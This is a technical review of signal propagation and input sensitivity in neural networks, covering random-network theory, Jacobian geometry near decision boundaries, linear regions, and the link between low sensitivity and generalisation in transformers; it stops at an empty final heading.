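Normalising the input to each block can greatly slow the growth of a difference in the residual stream. Suppose that there are fifty random blocks, and that the outputs of each block differ by as much as its inputs do, in an unrelated direction. Without normalisation, the squared difference in the stream doubles at every block and grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵ overall. Now suppose that each block's input is normalised, and that the stream's mean square starts at 1 and increases by 1 at every block. Block l then multiplies the squared difference by only 1 + 1/l, and all fifty together multiply it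 by 51. The squared length of the stream also grows by a factor of 51, so the difference does not grow relative to the stream.

### Wide random networks

The standard theory of how differences spread describes networks before training, when their weights are random. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked it out for plain networks with very wide layers. Each layer has N units and computes

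h_new = Wφ(h) + b.

Here h is the vector of inputs to the nonlinear function φ. The weights in W are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance σ_w²/N, and the biases in b are Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance σ_b². Dividing the weight variance by the width N keeps the total input to a unit at a similar size in narrow and wide layers.

Let q be the mean square of the entries of h. Each entry is a sum of many independent terms, so in a wide layer the entries behave like √q z, where z is a standard Gaussian variable. This gives the value of q at the next layer, where E is the average over z:

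q_new = σ_w² E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_b².

With tanh units, q often settles to a fixed value within about four layers.

Now change h by a small vector u. The output of unit j changes by φ′(hⱼ)uⱼ, where φ′ is the slope of φ, so entry i of the next layer changes by

Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ′(hⱼ)uⱼ.

The weights are independent and have mean zero, so the cross terms vanish when we average the square of this sum. What remains is (σ_w²/N) Σⱼ φ′(hⱼ)²uⱼ². The next layer has N entries, so the squared length of the whole change is on average σ_w² Σⱼ φ′(hⱼ)²uⱼ². If u has no particular relation to h, we can replace each squared slope with its average. One layer then multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs by

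χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q z)²].

Larger weights raise χ, and saturated units lower it.

Even a small difference between χ and 1 has a large effect in a deep network. Over 50 layers, χ = 1.1 multiplies the squared distance by about 117, so the distance itself grows about elevenfold. With χ = 0.9, the factor is about 0.005, and the distance falls to about 7% of its starting value.

A ReLU's slope is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so E[φ′²] = 1/2 for any q, and χ = σ_w²/2. The widely used He initialisation sets the weight variance to σ_w² = 2, which gives χ = 1 exactly. For tanh, χ depends on q and therefore on the biases too. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) gives σ_w² = 1.95 with σ_b² = 0.09 as one combination for which χ = 1.

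### Order and chaos

When χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered regime, where all inputs become more alike with depth. Above 1, it is in the chaotic regime, where nearby inputs move apart. In a tanh network, the activations are bounded, so the distance eventually levels off at a value that does not depend on how close the two inputs started. Poole and colleagues called this transient chaos because a network has a limited number of layers, while chaos strictly refers to behavior over unlimited time.

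The boundary between the regimes, χ = 1, is the "edge of chaos". Only very small differences keep their size there. *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) gives an integral for how the correlation between two inputs changes in a ReLU network.

Without noise, the integral in *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* reduces to a slope of 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π at correlation c. The slope reaches 1 only at c = 1, where the inputs are identical. With no biases, two inputs that start at right angles have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two. Clearly different inputs therefore become more similar, even where tiny differences keep their size.

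*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) uses χ to derive a limit on how deep a network can be and still train. In the ordered regime, the gap between the correlation and its final value of 1 shrinks like e^(−l/ξ) with depth l, where ξ = −1/ln χ. For χ = 0.9, ξ is about 9.5 layers, and for χ = 0.99 it is about 99.5. During backpropagation, the squared length of the gradient is also multiplied by χ at each layer, so gradients vanish in the ordered regime and explode in the chaotic one. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, plain networks trained successfully only when their depth was not much larger than ξ.

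Residual connections slow the growth or shrinkage of a difference. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, studied random residual networks without normalisation. With tanh units, gradients grew roughly as exp(√L) over L layers, instead of exp(L). The residual stream grows in magnitude with depth and saturates more units, so later blocks add less and less to a difference. ReLU units do not saturate this way, and their gradients still grew exponentially in the full version of the residual network.

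### Networks of finite width

The factor χ is exact only for infinitely wide layers. In a real network, the factor varies from layer to layer, so a typical network differs from the average. Suppose each layer multiplies the squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average squared distance over many networks stays the same, but in most networks it falls by about 1% every two layers. A few networks with unusually large growth keep the average up.

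Caesar treats the logarithm of the squared distance as a random walk and calculates its average step. For ReLU networks with a weight variance of 2, the step is about −2.5/N per layer, where N is the layer width. At a width of 64, fifty layers therefore cut the typical squared distance to about 14% of its starting value, while at a width of 4,096 they leave about 97%. Slightly larger weights correct for this shrinkage, but the correction had little effect on accuracy. In tanh networks with 96 layers of 64 units, average accuracy on MNIST was 90.3% with the correction and 89.3% without it, which is within the margin of error.

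### Finite-time Lyapunov exponents

Because χ is an average over random weights and directions, it cannot show how sensitivity varies between inputs. A finite-time Lyapunov exponent can. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, define the largest one at input x as

λ(x) = (1/L) ln σ₁(x),

where σ₁(x) is the largest singular value of the Jacobian from the input to layer L. Depth plays the part of time. An exponent of 0.05 over 50 layers means that the most sensitive direction stretches by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12.

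Most differences can shrink even when the exponent is positive. The earlier Jacobian, with one singular value of 10 and ninety of 1, shortens a random step in a 3,072-value input to about a quarter of its length. In a network of 50 layers, its λ would still be positive, at 0.046.

Storm and colleagues trained tanh networks with eight hidden layers of 50 units, using three different initial weight variances. Before training, the exponents were mostly negative for the smallest variance and mostly positive for the largest. After training, all three distributions were centred near zero, although the exponents still varied considerably between inputs. In narrow networks trained to separate two classes, the total stretch at the most sensitive inputs levelled off as depth increased. Those networks only had to turn the gap between neighbouring examples of different classes into an output difference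 of about 1, regardless of depth. The second singular value kept shrinking exponentially with depth.

Larger networks do not necessarily have an exponent of zero after training. *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (Vock and Meisel, 2025) examined 80 trained ImageNet classifiers and found a positive exponent in every one, with more accurate models generally closer to zero. These models differ in many other ways, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that the exponent affects accuracy. Vock and Meisel tested this more directly on MNIST by penalising exponents far from a chosen target during training. Accuracy was highest when the exponent was near zero, but MNIST is an easy task and the result may not carry over to larger models.

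### Following a perturbation through a language model

Jaca and colleagues tracked small differences through DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a language model with 28 layers and a residual stream of 1,536 numbers per token. They made slightly perturbed copies of a token's embedding, ran the model on each, and measured how far apart the activations were after every layer. They repeated the layer measurements on Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and found the same pattern.

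The difference grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle of the network, and decreased in the last layers. The paper suggests that the model mixes information from the context in the middle layers and then determines the next token. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The curve shows the absolute size of the difference, so if the norm of the residual stream grows through the middle layers, the difference is already shrinking there relative to the stream.

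In the level stretch, the size of the difference was proportional to r^(0.993 ± 0.007), where r is the size of the original perturbation. Doubling r therefore almost exactly doubled the response, as the linear approximation predicts. Unlike a Lyapunov exponent, this exponent does not measure growth per layer. It also applies only to small perturbations, so it is compatible with the abrupt shifts that appear when one input is blended into another and that sharpen with depth. Replacing a whole token is also a much larger change, and its effect may grow or shrink differently across the layers.

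For very small r, the measured difference stopped falling and stayed at about 0.0005. This is the gap between adjacent numbers from 0.5 to 1 in the model's 16-bit arithmetic, so the floor reflects rounding.

The researchers also measured the attention and feed-forward parts of each block separately. The largest singular value of each part was above 1 at every layer. On average over directions, the feed-forward part stretched differences in all but the first few layers, yet the total difference grew fastest in those early layers. Normalisation may explain this, since dividing by S enlarges differences when the residual stream is still short. The largest singular value of attention grew roughly as the square root of the number of tokens, faster than the fourth root that Castin and colleagues found for ordinary text, so the rate may depend on the model.

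The "chaos" in the paper's title mainly refers to text generation. When the model answered slightly perturbed prompts, about 90% of pairs of answers began with identical tokens, then differed in one token and quickly diverged. The divergence came in jumps, and exponential curves generally fit it poorly, so the result shows that a tiny perturbation can eventually change the text but is weak evidence for chaos in the strict sense.

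### Differential attention layer by layer

In their October 2025 work on differential attention, Takahashi and colleagues tested image models by adding random noise of up to 8/255 per pixel to the images and estimating a local Lipschitz constant for the attention in each layer. The higher estimates already mentioned for differential attention appeared in both small vision transformers and versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Later layers were often less sensitive than earlier ones.

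This resembles the late decrease in the language model, but the measurements differ. Takahashi and colleagues define their constant by the change in the attention map, which can become small while the difference in the residual stream is still large. Random noise may also miss the most sensitive directions.

Deeper models with differential attention had higher sensitivity estimates, averaged over their layers, than shallow ones. Yet attacks that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 succeeded less often against the deeper models, so greater sensitivity in the attention layers did not make their predictions less stable. This advantage disappeared when the limit was raised to 4/255.

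The paper argues that the benefit of differential attention builds up with depth because each layer subtracts noise common to its two attention maps. Its formal argument compares two upper bounds, (αL_DA)^D for differential attention and (L_base)^D for standard attention. D is the number of layers, L_DA and L_base are the average Lipschitz constants per layer, and α is the share of a perturbation that survives the subtraction. The paper concludes that the bounds cross at some depth, but they cannot if the averages stay fixed, because whichever bound is lower for one layer is lower for any number of layers. The experiments do show an improvement with depth, but this argument does not explain it.

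### Where the random-network theory fails

Part of the theory still works after training. Jaca and colleagues used the same kind of averaging to predict how much each feed-forward part stretches a random difference. They needed only the overall size of the weight matrices and the activity of the units, but both had to be measured in the trained model. The predictions were close to the exact values in most layers, and worst in the second and third, where a few unusual tokens dominated the average. A single value of χ repeated over all layers would predict steady growth or decay, but in the full network the difference grows, levels off and then shrinks.

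The theory fails more seriously when it treats all directions alike. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for every block of three language models, using 1,000 text samples. They multiplied the Jacobians together and calculated an effective rank from the squared singular values. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank was about 436 for the last block alone and 6.7 for all 32 blocks together.

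A comparison of OLMo 3 7B before and after training separates the effect of training from that of the architecture. The product of the Jacobians across all its layers had an effective rank of about 326 with random weights and 42 after training. Depth alone therefore concentrates sensitivity in fewer directions, and training concentrates it much further. The true drop in rank may be larger, because the calculation kept at most 512 directions when multiplying the Jacobians.

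Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end of the network. Their measure, effective rank, doesn't establish this, because it can fall when a few directions grow, even if the others pass through unchanged. The calculation also ran each token through a block by itself, which leaves out the effect of other tokens through attention.

The random theory assumes that the weights of successive layers are unrelated. After training, this remained nearly true between blocks, in that the directions in which one block's output changed most matched the directions to which the next block was most sensitive about as often as expected by chance. Training mainly changed the blocks themselves, creating a mismatch between the directions that a block stretches most and the directions in which the stretched differences come out. When the researchers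 removed this mismatch from Llama's Jacobians while keeping their eigenvalues, the effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4. The same operation had almost no effect on the untrained OLMo model.

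## Where among its possible inputs is a trained network most sensitive?

A trained classifier is usually most sensitive near its decision boundaries, the places in input space where its predicted class changes. The evidence comes from toy problems, image classifiers and recurrent networks, and there are several exceptions. High sensitivity alone is not reliable evidence that a region lies at the edge of a category the network has learned, because regions can be sensitive for other reasons.

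### The volume element

The pullback metric G = JᵀJ is a different matrix at each input, so many inputs are easier to compare using a single number for each. One such number is the volume element, √det G, which is the factor by which a layer magnifies a tiny volume of inputs. It equals the product of J's singular values.

For the earlier layer with a comparing unit and a summing unit, the volume element at x₁ = x₂ is 14.1 × 0.14, or about 2, so a tiny square of inputs becomes a region of activations with about twice the area. At x₁ − x₂ = 0.5, the comparing unit has saturated and the volume element is only 0.00036. The volume element does not show which direction the layer stretches. A layer with two singular values of 1.4 would also double areas, but it would be equally sensitive in every direction.

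When the input has more dimensions than the layer, G has some zero eigenvalues at every input, so its determinant is always zero. The usual remedy is to take the square root of the product of the nonzero eigenvalues. This measures magnification only along the directions the layer responds to. For the comparing unit on its own, it is the length of the gradient.

In a layer with 512 nonzero singular values, raising all of them by 1% multiplies the volume element by about 160, while doubling only the largest multiplies it by 2. A change in the volume element can therefore come mostly from directions to which the layer is only weakly sensitive.

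### Wide networks before training

Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, first worked out the metric of a random network with one hidden layer. If each of the n units computes φ(w·x + b)/√n, then

G = (1/n) Σⱼ φ′(zⱼ)² wⱼwⱼᵀ,

where zⱼ = wⱼ·x + bⱼ is the input to unit j's nonlinear function. With infinitely many units and Gaussian weights, this average depends only on the distribution of the weights, which has no preferred direction. Rotating the input about the origin therefore leaves the volume element unchanged. For an input with d coordinates,

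√det G = e^(dΩ/2) √(1 + 2‖x‖²Ω′).

Here e^Ω is the variance of the weights times the average squared slope of φ, and Ω′ is the derivative of Ω with respect to ‖x‖². Both depend only on the length of x. When φ is the error function, which is S-shaped, magnification is highest at the origin and falls with distance as more units saturate. When φ(z) = z², magnification rises with distance.

This geometry is unrelated to the task unless the task depends only on the input's length. It also persists through training in the "lazy" regime, where the weights change too little to alter the representation much.

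With two inputs and a finite number of units, the formula shows how training could break the symmetry:

det G = (1/n²) Σ_{j<k} M²ⱼₖ φ′(zⱼ)² φ′(zₖ)².

Mⱼₖ is the determinant of the matrix formed by the weight vectors of units j and k, which is zero if the vectors are parallel. Magnification is therefore high where pairs of units with different weight directions are both on the steep part of their activation curves. Training can move many of these places close together.

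### Magnification near decision boundaries

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained networks with sigmoid units to separate points above and below the curve y = 0.6 sin(7x − 1). Before training, the peaks of the volume element had no clear relation to the curve. After training, they lay close to it, most clearly in a network with 250 hidden units. With five units, the pattern was too coarse to follow the curve's shape. A network with three hidden layers magnified areas near the boundary in every layer, and the contrast with other areas grew with depth.

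In a network trained on MNIST digits, the volume element along blends (1 − t)x₁ + tx₂ of two images varied without clear structure before training. After training, it rose near the middle of the path, roughly where the predicted digit changed. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-34, a 34-layer residual network with 92% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, gave a similar result for blends of images such as a horse and a frog. On planes through three images, the volume element was largest where several decision boundaries met. Replacing the network's smooth GELU units with ReLUs did not change the pattern.

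Blended photographs don't look like real ones, so a network might respond to them in unusual ways. As a partial check, the researchers measured the volume element at ambiguous digits from a generative model. It was larger on average than at clean test digits, but they called this check preliminary.

The effect does not require labels during training. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 with Barlow Twins, a method that trains a network to give similar representations to two distorted copies of the same image. They then fitted a linear classifier to the network's activations and found the largest volume elements near the classifier's boundaries. With SimCLR, another method that needs no labels, they instead found a dip in volume elements at the boundaries. They suspect this is because SimCLR scales every representation to unit length, which may make straight-line distance between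 activations the wrong measure, but they did not test this.

On a plane through three photographs of frogs, where the network classified every point as a frog, magnification varied only slightly and with no clear pattern. On a plane through three photographs of aeroplanes, the network misclassified some points as ships and magnified the area near this false boundary. Magnification therefore follows the network's predictions, whether or not they are correct.

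A network's output weights can also separate the classes without the hidden layer magnifying the decision boundary. On XOR, a task with four training points in which opposite corners of a square belong to the same class, networks with up to 500 hidden units learned the correct classes. But as the width increased, their volume element became spherically symmetric, as in the theory of random networks.

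The magnification is also relative. The ResNet's singular values fell during training at the photographs the researchers examined, so part of the contrast comes from lower sensitivity near ordinary images. In some MNIST networks, the smallest eigenvalues came close to the limit of what 64-bit arithmetic can represent, and the researchers warned that discarding them could hide the effect. Their result therefore doesn't establish that a layer's strongest directions become more sensitive near a boundary.

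### Three neurons and a circle

The effect is easier to follow when the input varies along a single curve. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, trained a network with three tanh units on points of a circle, x = (cos θ, sin θ). The correct output was 1 on the upper half and −1 on the lower half, so the boundaries were at θ = 0 and θ = π. The metric along the circle has one entry, the squared speed at which the activations z move as the angle changes:

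G = ‖dz/dθ‖².

After training, G was largest around the two boundaries. An untrained network did not show this effect.

A simplified solution shows why. If every unit computes tanh(3 sin θ), the activations move at a speed proportional to

|cos θ| (1 − tanh²(3 sin θ)).

The speed drops to 16% of its peak at 30 degrees past a boundary and to zero at 90 degrees, in the middle of the category. Saturation causes only part of this drop. A linear unit computing 3 sin θ would also be most sensitive at the boundary, because the height of a point on the circle changes fastest there. Its speed would be 87% of its peak at 30 degrees and zero at 90. Some of the stretching therefore comes from ignoring the horizontal coordinate, which is irrelevant to the task.

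### Sensitivity that changes during a task

A recurrent network updates an internal state as its input arrives, so its sensitivity can change while it performs a task. Pellegrino and Chadwick gave one such network two noisy inputs and a cue indicating which one mattered. At the end, the network had to classify that input as positive or negative. They computed how much the state changed with each input at every moment, holding the noise fixed.

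Early on, the state was about equally sensitive to both inputs. By the time the network answered, the state had become much less sensitive to the irrelevant input. The network had also stretched the representation near zero on the relevant input, where the correct answer changes.

In a second task, the network received two angles in turn and had to reproduce them after a delay. During the delay, its states kept the stable shape of a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface with one circular direction for each angle. While the network recalled one angle, it compressed differences in the other. The required output was continuous, so higher sensitivity marked the information the network was using at that moment rather than a category boundary.

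Pellegrino and Chadwick point out that networks with different connections can have the same metric. A map of sensitive regions is therefore not enough to determine how the network computes its answer.

### Boundaries in hidden layers and in the output

A hidden layer may separate categories that matter only as a step towards the answer. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) studied this in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, using pairs of continuous inputs, such as two angles. Each input was "on" over half of its range and "off" over the other half. The networks had to combine the two on-off values with a logical rule, such as AND, which is true only if both are on.

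The hidden layer stretched the space near the boundary of each separate input, while the output layer stretched it only where the final answer changed. Under AND, for example, the answer is false whenever the second angle is off. Moving the first angle across its boundary then changes the hidden activations a lot without changing the answer.

The pattern of sensitivity also depended on the architecture. On the XOR task, where the answer is true when exactly one input is on, a network with two hidden layers first separated on inputs from off inputs and then combined the results. A network with one hidden layer had to do both at once, and its sensitivity rose and fell in a more complicated way. The two networks were similarly accurate, so accuracy on a task does not determine where a given layer will be most sensitive.

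Adding random noise to the angles during training made the hidden layer less sensitive near the boundaries. The network's output also changed more gradually there, following the probability that a noisy angle truly belonged to each half. The height of a sensitivity peak therefore depends partly on how uncertain the training data are near the boundary.

### Linear regions crowd around the boundary

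In a ReLU network, the Jacobian changes only at the borders between linear regions, so researchers can also locate these borders. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, trained a network on 1,000 MNIST digits and computed its exact linear regions on a plane through three training images. Late in training, the borders moved away from the images and gathered around the decision boundary, leaving large linear regions around the images.

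The output's slope was also largest near the decision boundary, so here dense regions coincided with high sensitivity in the output, though density alone does not imply sensitivity. Humayun and colleagues could not explain why the borders move so late in training. Training on randomly labelled digits delayed the move. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input using its average and spread over a batch of examples, weakened or removed the effect.

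Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, explain part of the connection between region density and sensitivity. They add a little random noise to every bias and calculate how densely the borders cover the neighbourhood of an input x. A unit that can affect the output contributes about

‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)),

where zᵢ is the unit's input before subtracting the bias and ρᵢ is the probability density of the noisy bias. The contribution is large if zᵢ changes quickly with x and is close to the value at which the unit switches. Averaged over the data, the total density gives an upper bound on how much the network's output varies. An output that varies a lot therefore requires dense regions.

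*Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counted every region within a square of the input space of small two-input networks. With 200 randomly labelled training points, the count rose from 1,151 to 2,436 during training. With 10,000, it fell from 1,152 to 41, and the network failed to form an effective decision boundary. When the labels followed a simple pattern, the regions and the boundary became finer together. Regions can therefore become dense even when the labels follow no general rule, as they did with the 200 randomly labelled points.

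### Does a sensitive region mark a learned category?

Batch normalisation can crowd linear regions around the data for reasons unrelated to categories. During training, it replaces a unit's input z with γ(z − μ)/s + β, where μ and s are the mean and spread of z over the batch, and γ and β are learned. A ReLU unit then switches at

z = μ − βs/γ.

Batch normalisation's shift parameter, β, starts at zero, so every unit initially switches at its batch average, regardless of the labels. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* that the borders where units switch also crossed small neighbourhoods of the data more often in trained networks with batch normalisation than in trained networks without it, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and other data.

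Blending images can also create a peak in magnification without any training. The midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 71% as long as either of them. In the wide random networks with S-shaped units described above, magnification is highest at the origin, so it would be higher at the midpoint than at the ends. A study of blended inputs should therefore include an untrained network for comparison. The networks of Zavatone-Veth and colleagues showed no clear pattern along the blends before training, so this effect doesn't explain their results.

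A stronger control is to move only the category boundary. On the circle, this means rotating the boundary by an angle α and retraining the same network from the same starting weights on the same points. Brandon and colleagues show that the best weights on cos θ and sin θ then rotate by the same angle, from (0, 1) to (−sin α, cos α). A sensitivity peak caused by the category should therefore move by α, while a peak caused by the architecture, the normalisation or the distribution of inputs should stay where it was.

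With photographs, one could instead retrain the network with horses and frogs as a single class. If the peak in sensitivity between a horse and a frog marks a category boundary, retraining should shrink or remove it. The plane of frogs was a weaker control because it changed the images as well as the categories.

If the peak moves, it depends on the labels, but it may not reflect a real regularity, since a boundary around randomly labelled points would move too. One test is to train a second network on new examples of the same task. The boundary should reappear in about the same place only if it reflects a real regularity. To find out whether a peak belongs to an intermediate category or to the final answer, one can change only the rule that combines the categories. Switching from AND to OR, for example, moves the boundary of the answer but not the boundaries of the categories. These controls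 are practical for small networks, but retraining is rarely an option for large language models, where it is also unclear what the abrupt transitions between plateaus reflect.

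## Is a less sensitive network one that has learned a general rule?

A network can classify every training example correctly by learning a rule that also covers new examples, or by fitting the examples one at a time. A network that has learned such a rule generalises better, meaning it performs better on inputs outside the training set. Low sensitivity is a plausible sign of a general rule, because a network that fits unrelated examples individually may have to change its output sharply between neighbouring inputs. Experiments on image classifiers largely support this, but the reasoning fails for rules that depend on every detail of the input. Nearly all the studies of this question measured the network's output rather than its hidden activations.

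### Thousands of image classifiers

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained more than 335,000 fully connected networks in their largest experiment. The networks had 2 to 65 layers and up to 65,536 units per layer, and also differed in nonlinear function, training algorithm and other settings. The researchers mostly compared networks that classified every training image correctly, to separate generalisation from the ability to fit the data. On CIFAR-10, 2,160 networks met this condition.

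They measured sensitivity in two ways. The first was the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities, averaged over test images. The second was the number of times that units switched from one linear piece to another as an image shifted sideways in small steps and returned to its starting position.

The networks were less sensitive near the training data than away from it. The researchers trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and moved the input around an ellipse that passed through three training digits. Both measures of sensitivity dropped sharply near the digits. They stayed level on random ellipses, which almost never come near real data. The networks were also less sensitive between digits of the same class than between digits of different classes, which fits the evidence that sensitivity peaks near decision boundaries.

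On all four image datasets in the study, networks with a smaller Jacobian norm also tended to have a smaller generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. The researchers then compared pairs of networks that differed in only one choice. Both the gap and the norm were smaller with correct labels instead of random ones, with extra training images made by shifting and flipping, with ReLU units instead of saturating ones, and with small training batches instead of the whole dataset at once. The comparison of labels is the most relevant here because only the network trained on correct labels had a rule to learn. It was less sensitive than the network trained on random labels, even though both fitted their training data perfectly.

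The count of switches was less useful. It followed the generalisation gap in most of the paired comparisons, but not across networks of different sizes, because a larger network has more units that can switch.

### Confidence can look like low sensitivity

The Jacobian of the class probabilities depends on the network's confidence as well as on how fast its class scores change with the input. With two classes, let z be the first class's score minus the second's, and let p be the probability of the first class. The slope of p is then p(1 − p) times the slope of z. If z is 3 and its slope is 1, then p is 0.953 and its slope is 0.045. Doubling both scores doubles z and its slope, but p rises to 0.998 and its slope falls to 0.005. The probabilities are now about nine times less sensitive to the input, even though the scores are twice as sensitive and the predicted class is the same for every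 input.

Novak and colleagues reported that the Jacobian of the class scores, or logits, predicted test performance less well than the Jacobian of the probabilities. Part of the correlation between the probability Jacobian and test performance may therefore come from confidence rather than a smoother map. This matters for hidden layers because their activations, unlike probabilities, are not limited to values between 0 and 1.

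The same factor limits what we can infer from the norm about a single image. If the scores have similar slopes everywhere, the sensitivity of the correct class's probability is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is now that probability. This is close to zero whenever the network is confident, whether it is right or wrong. Novak and colleagues found misclassified test images whose Jacobian norm was many orders of magnitude smaller than that of correctly classified ones. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, so a high norm is stronger evidence of an error than a low norm is of a correct classification.

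### What later work confirmed and limited

*Why neural networks find simple solutions* (2022) introduced a related measure, geometric complexity, which is the squared Frobenius norm of the logits' Jacobian averaged over a dataset. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) cites Novak and colleagues as evidence that geometric complexity correlates strongly with generalisation. That is a generous reading, since their strong results were for the Jacobian of the probabilities, not the logits. Hoffman and colleagues' MNIST networks were equally accurate even though their logit Jacobians differed thirtyfold in norm, which is another reason for caution.

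*The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2024) applies the measure to the network's embedding, the hidden representation that feeds the classifier. Neural collapse is the tendency of representations to gather tightly around one point per class. The paper assumes that the data satisfy a Poincaré inequality, under which the variance of a smooth function is at most a constant times its average squared slope. A hidden layer with low average sensitivity must then have little spread within each class. The paper's bound divides this spread by the distances between the class averages, so shrinking all the activations equally does not improve it. The paper also derives a bound on generalisation from the same quantity. This is the closest link between the sensitivity of a hidden layer and generalisation, but an upper bound does not show that reducing sensitivity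 will improve a given network.

Other work examines how many directions a network is sensitive to. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Oymak and colleagues, which found that trained networks often have a few large singular values and linked this pattern to generalisation. *Neural Expansion* makes a similar link. But Chung and Kim expected sensitivity in many independent directions to help with images of several objects, because the network should need it to match each shape to its position. In their tests, Barlow Twins had evenly spread singular values, while three widely used image models, CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, were sensitive mainly to a few directions. This result does not contradict that of Novak and colleagues, because a network can have a small Jacobian norm and still respond to many directions. However, it does mean that fewer sensitive directions are not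 better for every task.

Novak and colleagues explained their correlation by noting that a slight change to a photograph rarely changes what it shows, so the correct classification is itself insensitive to small changes. They warned against extending the result to tasks such as weather forecasting, where the correct answer may be sensitive to small changes.

### Counting bit flips

Boolean functions, which turn a string of bits into a single bit, let researchers compare a network's sensitivity with that of the correct rule. The sensitivity of a function f at a string x is the number of single-bit flips in x that change f(x). The average sensitivity of f is the mean of this number over all strings of the same length.

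On three bits, a function that copies the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1, because only flipping that bit changes the output. The majority function outputs whichever value is more common. Its sensitivity is 0 at 000 and 111, and 2 at each of the other six strings, which gives an average of 12/8, or 1.5. Parity records whether the number of ones is odd or even. Every flip changes it, so its average sensitivity is 3.

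The differences are much larger for long strings:

| Function | Average sensitivity, 3 bits | Average sensitivity, 101 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| Random output for each string (expected value) | 1.5 | 50.5 |
| Parity | 3 | 101 |

Parity is a general rule that takes one short sentence to state, but it is twice as sensitive as a table of random outputs. Low sensitivity is therefore not the same as having a rule. It measures something narrower, namely how far the output depends on combinations of many bits. If we write bits as 1 and −1, every Boolean function is a unique sum of products of bits. The majority of three bits, for example, is

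(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

The average sensitivity is the sum of each squared coefficient times the number of bits in its product. Here, three terms contribute 1/4 × 1 each and one contributes 1/4 × 3, which again gives 1.5. A function with low average sensitivity has most of its weight on products of few bits.

### Evidence that transformers favour low sensitivity

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. With weights drawn uniformly at random between −10 and 10, transformers were much more likely than LSTMs to compute functions of very low sensitivity. With the smaller starting weights common in practice, both had low sensitivity, though the transformers' was somewhat lower.

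The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Sensitivity rose during training, but transformers ended up less sensitive even though both kinds fitted the labels. Random labels follow no rule that a network could learn, so the difference shows a bias in the architecture.

When the labels followed a real rule, which network generalised better depended on the rule. Transformers learned the parity of 4 chosen bits out of 40, even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. LSTMs fitted the same training data but did little better than chance on new strings. On the parity of all 40 bits, LSTMs generalised well and transformers struggled even to fit the data. This pattern matches the sensitivity of the two rules, which is 4 for the first and 40 for the second. But Bhattamishra and colleagues said that the bias towards low sensitivity does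 not directly explain the transformers' success on sparse rules, which depend on only a few bits.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, tested how the bias affects strings that are missing from the training set. They trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, labelled by a random function, and had them predict the labels of the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, especially with less training data.

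Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, extended the comparison to images and text. They added random noise to one image patch or one token embedding at a time and recorded how often the prediction changed.

| Task | Transformer | Other network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 (small vision transformer) | 0.083 (ResNet-18) |
| ImageNet | 0.019 (ViT-L/16) | 0.034 (ConvNeXt) |
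| Recognising paraphrases | 0.002 (RoBERTa) | 0.15 (LSTM) |
| Recognising duplicate questions | 0.03 (RoBERTa) | 0.09 (LSTM) |

A ConvMixer, which divides images into patches but has no attention, also scored 0.083 on CIFAR-10. Dividing the image into patches is therefore not enough to explain the gap.

The results for text are harder to interpret. The researchers scaled the embeddings to a variance of about 1 but used noise with a variance of 15 in each coordinate, so the noise was almost four times as large as the embedding. The test therefore resembled destroying a token more than changing it slightly. Noise with a variance of 4 gave similar results, but it was still twice as large as the embedding. Bhattamishra and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for transformers on two sets of film reviews, where the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

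Lower sensitivity did have practical benefits for images. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a vision transformer with a penalty on how much its output changed when they added noise to an image patch. The penalty made the model more accurate on blurred and otherwise corrupted images. A random change to the model's weights also altered its output about a quarter as much as it did without the penalty.

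### Why parity is hard for transformers

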